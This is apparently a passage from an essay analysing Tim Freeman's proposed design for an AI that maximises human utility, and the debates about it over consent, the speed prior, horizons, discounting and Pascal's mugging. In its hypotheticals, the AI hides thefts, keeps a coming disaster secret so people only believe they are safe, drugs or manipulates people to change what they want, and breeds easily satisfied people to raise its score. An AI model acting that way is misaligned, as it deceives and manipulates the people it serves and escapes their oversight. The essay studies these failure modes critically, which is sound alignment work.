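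The narrow definition has some merit. When two people trade willingly, both usually expect to gain, so neither needs the respect coefficient to protect them. When one person takes something by force, the other loses, and a high ratio blocks most such plans. The coefficient therefore provides much of what people want from consent without requiring the AI to understand the concept. It fails in cases like the kidney example, where the gain is very large, and in cases like Ann's, where the AI interferes with a person for her own benefit.

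### McCluskey and the grocer

McCluskey objected to this kind of adjustment because he thought a general solution would be more likely to work in conditions nobody has yet imagined. In his example of paying the grocer, he regarded property rights as a subgoal that serves something people want more fundamentally. He asked why people shouldn't accept that an AI had found something better if it gave up property rights after modelling their effects.

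Suppose the forced transfer in the table is an apple that the AI takes for Ann without paying. Ann gains 5 points and the grocer loses 3. Paying would leave Ann 1 point better off and the grocer no worse off. With equal coefficients, taking the apple scores 2 and paying for it scores 1, so the AI takes it. But if grocers learn that the AI doesn't pay, they will stock fewer apples. If fifty customers each lose a point as a result, taking the apple scores −48 and the AI pays. McCluskey's AI would reach the usual answer here without a respect coefficient, and it would know why the answer was right. It could also notice if that reason no longer applied, for instance because apples had become free to produce.

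McCluskey's argument is weaker where the theft has no such consequences. If the grocer will never notice one missing apple, nobody changes their behaviour, and an AI with equal coefficients takes the apple. A skilled AI could hide many of its thefts. McCluskey might reply that these thefts do more good than harm and that people should welcome them. Freeman's prediction about Robin Hood behaviour suggests that many people would not, at least if they found out about them.

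A high ratio also protects people from the AI's mistakes, an advantage that Freeman's emails do not mention. Suppose taking something from Bob would actually harm him by 30 points and benefit Ann by 10, but the AI estimates her gain at 40. With equal coefficients, the AI takes it and does net harm. At a ratio of 10, it would need to estimate her gain at more than 300. The AI has to infer both people's wants from their behaviour and has no settled scale for comparing them, so errors as large as the one in this example seem likely.

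McCluskey's post includes no reply from Freeman, but Freeman had come close to answering the objection two days earlier in his email to Fox. There he defended the ratio as a way to avoid giving people a reason to oppose the AI. This practical argument doesn't depend on present-day property rights being correct. But Freeman also wrote that he would set the ratio by his dislike of violent crime, which is the kind of tuning McCluskey objected to.

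McCluskey made the same complaint about Pascal's wager. Freeman's paper had treated it as a problem that considering Heaven and Hell might make the AI's decisions about apples hard to predict. McCluskey answered that humans reason badly about very small probabilities, so a rational AI that surprised them was more likely to be right about the wager than they were. This may be so, but Freeman's bound on utility limits the wager's influence and also helps in comparing people's preferences. Hausman argued that such comparisons are impossible on an unbounded scale, which has no top or bottom from which to measure how satisfied a person is. Removing the bound would therefore make Dai's problem worse.

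McCluskey suggested that if people had no decent way to verify that the AI was serving them, they must not understand well enough what they meant by maximising utility. But his own proposal depends on that understanding at least as much as Freeman's does. To check whether abolishing property had made people better off overall, they would have to weigh some people's gains against others' losses, and Dai had asked Freeman how anyone could do that.

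## Can the design be computed, and how would it treat people over time?

Peter McCluskey praised the paper for coming close to what people would need "if we had unlimited computing power". That condition could mean that no program could carry out the design, however long it ran, or that a program could do so only with more time or memory than anyone will ever have. Freeman's emails suggest the second.

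### Possible in principle

Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from evidence, also favours short programs, but it ignores how long they run, as Yudkowsky noted in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). A ten-bit program gets the same weight whether it finishes in a second or in a trillion years. A program that has run for a century without producing anything may be about to make a perfect prediction, or it may be stuck in a loop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can always determine which. The learner can therefore never safely discard the program, and it has no way to determine how far its current answer is from the right one.

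The speed prior avoids this because it gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Suppose a program of L bits that runs for t steps has weight 2^(−L)/t, and no program is the beginning of another. Then all the programs still running after T steps have a combined weight of at most 1/T. If the AI's best explanation so far is 100 bits long and takes about a million steps, its weight is about 2^(−120). Once the AI has run every program for 1.3 × 10^38 steps, the unfinished ones together have at most a hundredth of that weight. This number of steps is absurdly large, but it is finite and the AI can calculate it in advance.

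Bounded utility and the time horizon keep the rest of the calculation finite. Each utility is one of, say, 1024 whole numbers, so the AI can write it down and compare it with another. The horizon limits the number of plans. An AI that picks one of ten actions every minute has 10^60 possible plans for the next hour, but it would have infinitely many with no horizon.

### Hopeless in practice

There are 2^100 programs of exactly 100 bits. A computer that tested a billion of them every second would take 40 trillion years to try them all, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A hundred bits is only about twelve letters in a text file, and a program that described how people perceive, believe and want things would surely be far longer.

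Freeman told Dai that he had tested his code. This is good evidence that he had specified the algorithm completely enough for a machine to run it, but not that the algorithm can explain a real person's behavior. At a million programs per second, trying every 30-bit program takes 18 minutes, every 40-bit program 13 days, and every 50-bit program 36 years. Unless the code searched much more efficiently than that, Freeman must have tested it on tiny invented worlds. Such tests can catch arithmetic mistakes, but they can't show whether the AI would be right about what a person wants.

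A usable version would need shortcuts, and McCluskey's praise doesn't apply to them. An AI that examines a small fraction of the possible explanations will use the best one it finds. For the woman looking for coffee, it might find a program with only the rule "when the cupboard is empty, she walks to the shop". That rule predicts her behavior well on most days, but the AI couldn't use it to work out what to do for her when the shop is closed.

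### The horizon and the discount rate

The horizon makes the search finite, but it can also lead the AI to neglect later consequences. Suppose the horizon is the year 2100, and the AI can build either a cheap dam that will collapse in 2101 or a more expensive one that will last for centuries. If the AI ignores everything after 2100, it will build the cheap one.

Joshua Fox suggested exponential discounting instead, in which the AI multiplies the value of a benefit by the same factor for every year of delay. At 10% a year, a benefit counts for 0.9 of its value if it comes next year, 0.35 in ten years, and 0.00003 in a century. The AI's concern for the future fades gradually, with no cutoff date.

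Freeman agreed that this would fix the odd behaviours Fox had listed, but he thought it would add others. In his example, the AI discounts at 10% a year while the economy grows at 20%, and the price of a unit of utility stays the same. Say the AI has $1,000, which would buy Ann 10 points today. If it invests the money for a year, it will have $1,200, enough for 12 points, which it counts as 10.8. Each year of delay multiplies the value of the gift by

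1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08

After ten years, the AI values the gift at 21.6 points and still has the same reason to wait. Freeman concluded that the AI would delay all benefits until circumstances changed, and that the people it was supposed to serve might not like the delay.

Freeman's own bound on utility makes the example less extreme. Ann can't gain more than 1023 points, so the price of utility can't stay the same forever. If she starts at 0, the gift would buy her 954 points after 25 years and reach the top of her scale a year later. After that, waiting adds no points, and the discount reduces the value of those she gains. The AI would give Ann her money after 25 years, which is still a long time to wait for help.

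The example also counts against a horizon without discounting, which seems to be what the paper described. If the AI doesn't discount, each year of delay multiplies the value of the gift by 1.2 instead of 1.08, so it has an even stronger reason to wait. Ann's own impatience could stop it from waiting. If she values a benefit next year at 80% of the same benefit today, and the AI adopts her rate, waiting multiplies the value by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and the AI helps her now. Freeman's suggestion that the AI might infer discounting along with utilities would allow this. But the AI would then have to decide whether a smoker's impatience is part of what he wants or one of his mistakes.

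Discounting and bounded utility together appear to solve Freeman's problem of bounding the search without a horizon. If no year can be worth more than 1023 points to Ann, everything after the first century is worth at most

1023 × 0.9^100 / 0.1 ≈ 0.27 points

so the AI could stop its calculation there and lose almost nothing. Each tenfold increase in the number of people would add about 22 years to the calculation. This works only if the AI scores people's lives year by year, and the emails don't say whether it does.

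Freeman pointed Fox to a "horizon-free scheme" in a paper on vetta.org, the website of the AI researcher Shane Legg. The paper was most likely the one from 2006 in which Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of machine intelligence. They avoided both a horizon and a discount rate by capping the total reward an agent can ever receive. The cap keeps the sum finite, but it doesn't determine when an AI should stop searching. If Ann has received a tenth of her lifetime total by 2100, the rest could come at any later date. Freeman said only that the scheme might be part of a solution.

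### An AI that closes its books in 1000 years

Yudkowsky attacked both discounting and horizons in "Against Discount Rates", a blog post from 21 January 2008 (MinibearRex, 2011, *[SEQ RERUN] Against Discount Rates*). He complained about would-be AI builders who had the AI stop planning after a thousand years because they couldn't make their mathematics work for an infinite future. Such an AI, he wrote, would be happy to blow up the galaxy as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later.

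Tim Freeman answered in a comment that begins *Three points in response to Eliezer's post and one of his replies*. He argued that people don't want to live in a galaxy that will explode in a year. An AI that counts outcomes only for the next 1000 years still tries to give people what they want in the last of those years, so it will make sure the galaxy doesn't explode in the year after.

This answers Yudkowsky's example well, and it would also save the people below the cheap dam if they cared in 2100 about the following year. But it protects the future only as far as the people alive in the final year care about it. If they care about their grandchildren but hardly about anyone later, the AI has little reason to prevent a disaster that will strike 300 years after its horizon. It might even cause one if doing so made life slightly better for people in the meantime.

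The answer also depends on whether giving people what they want means preventing the explosion or only having them believe that the galaxy is safe. To prevent the explosion, the AI must predict events beyond its horizon, which loses some of the simplicity that the horizon was meant to provide. If belief is enough, the AI can stop predicting at the horizon, but it can also satisfy people by keeping the explosion secret. Freeman's email to Dai refers to a person's utility "in situation X", which sounds more like the actual state of the world than the person's beliefs about it.

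### Very small chances of very large stakes

The reply that Freeman mentioned in his opening line was Yudkowsky's warning to another commenter that people whose own utility is unbounded should never build an AI with a bounded utility function, because it could do infinite damage. Pascal's wager helps explain why Freeman thought unbounded utility was worse, since the wager depends on Heaven being infinitely good.

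Yudkowsky considered this version easy to answer. For every god who rewards belief, someone can imagine another who punishes it, such as one who admits only atheists to Heaven, so the infinities cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging* he replaced infinity with a very large finite number. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for extremely large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still.

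A huge number of victims takes only a few symbols to describe, so a preference for short programs doesn't make the threat nearly improbable enough to offset that number. When an AI multiplies the tiny probability by the number of victims, the result outweighs everything on Earth. A person would dismiss the threat, but Yudkowsky worried that an AI simply runs its code and has no separate common sense to reject the answer.

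Freeman's bound deals well with a threat to one person. At a ratio of ten, the AI counts a loss of 1023 points as 10,230. If the owner of five dollars would lose 1 point by giving them up, which the AI counts as 10, the AI hands over the money only if it thinks the threat has more than about a one in a thousand chance of being real. But Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a vast number of people, and Freeman's AI adds up harm across people, so limiting what each person can lose doesn't limit the total.

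The speed prior gives better protection here, provided that the AI uses it for the whole world as well as for human minds. Simulating N people takes at least N steps, so a program in which the threat is real has a weight of at most 2^(−L)/N. When the AI multiplies this by the loss to N people, N cancels:

(2^(−L) / N) × (10,230 × N) = 10,230 × 2^(−L)

The mugger can no longer make the threat more persuasive by naming a larger number.

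Yudkowsky had considered penalising long computations and called it "a hack that solves the problem", but he doubted that explanations requiring more computation are less likely to be true. An AI that believed this might take the galaxies for tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computation. Freeman's AI could make a similar mistake about people. A world with ten billion minds might take ten million times as long to compute as one containing only the thousand people the AI has observed. If describing the smaller world took fewer than about 23 extra bits, the AI would think it more likely, and would give little weight to harming people it had not observed.

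In his comment, Freeman defended the bound differently. He argued that some utilities of around 3^^^^3 have no short description, and that there isn't enough matter to write them down. People have heads of limited size and don't use higher mathematics to represent their desires, he said, so a bounded function can describe everything they want. His point about matter is sound, but his point about heads doesn't justify a bound as low as 1023. The rule "saving twice as many lives is twice as good" fits easily in a human head, and it has no upper limit. A person with a limited head can tell only a limited number of outcomes apart, so there must be some highest value, but it could be much higher. If the ceiling is too low, someone who cares deeply about distant strangers might reach the top of the scale at a thousand lives saved, and the AI would then have no reason on that person's behalf to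 save a million.

McCluskey trusted a rational AI over people on the wager. That is plausible for estimating probabilities, but an AI could estimate the mugger's honesty perfectly and still pay, because the problem is how much weight it gives to enormous stakes. Yudkowsky asked whether he was the one making the mistake, and said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over five dollars. McCluskey's own approach may support Freeman here. An AI that learned people's utilities from their behaviour would see them refuse to pay such muggers, and one simple explanation is that their utilities are bounded.

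### Making people easier to satisfy

An AI that ran for centuries could also raise its score by changing what people want. Nobody raised this objection with Freeman in the known exchanges, so the answer has to be inferred from the design.

Suppose Ann wants a garden. She is at 300 points without one and would be at 900 with one, but building it would cost her neighbours 50 points in total. The AI could instead give her a drug that made her perfectly content without a garden. At present she would hate this, and would rate such a life at 200. Once she had taken the drug, she would rate it at 1000. With a compassion coefficient of 1 and a respect coefficient of 10, the AI's decision depends on which of Ann's utility functions it uses:

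| Plan | Score by Ann's present wants | Score by Ann's later wants |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 |
| Build the garden | 600 − 500 = 100 | 600 − 500 = 100 |
| Drug her | 10 × (−100) = −1000 | 700 |

The drug harms Ann if the AI judges by her present wants, and the respect coefficient multiplies that harm by ten. If the AI judges by her later wants, the drug helps her, so the coefficient doesn't apply. Raising it would then leave the drug's score unchanged but make the drug more attractive relative to the garden, because the garden's harm to the neighbours would count for more. The right-hand column assumes that the AI measures Ann's baseline by the wants she would have without the drug. If it used her drugged wants for the baseline as well, she would be at 1000 either way, and drugging her would score 0.

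Freeman doesn't say in his emails which utility function the AI uses. The explanations in his design account for behaviour the AI has already observed, which suggests that it serves people's present wants. But his answer to Yudkowsky suggests that future wants count too, since an AI that serves people in a thousand years must consider the wants of people who don't exist yet. The design also models how minds change, so the AI could probably predict what the drug would do to Ann.

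An AI that judged everything by Ann's present wants would still have some reason to manipulate her. If she loves the city now but would come to prefer the country after living there for a year, the AI might discourage her from ever going. It would refrain from this only if it had inferred that she wants to be free to change her mind. It might also infer that she welcomes changes to her wants from experience and rejects those from a drug, but people seldom face that choice, so their behaviour offers little evidence about it.

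The AI might not need to change anyone who already exists, because over several centuries it could encourage the birth of people who are easy to please, or raise children to want very little. A child has few settled wants for the respect coefficient to protect, and someone not yet born has none. If the AI assigned a baseline of 0 to people who would otherwise never exist, each new person who was content at 1000 points would add 1000 to its score, which is more than it could gain by building Ann her garden.
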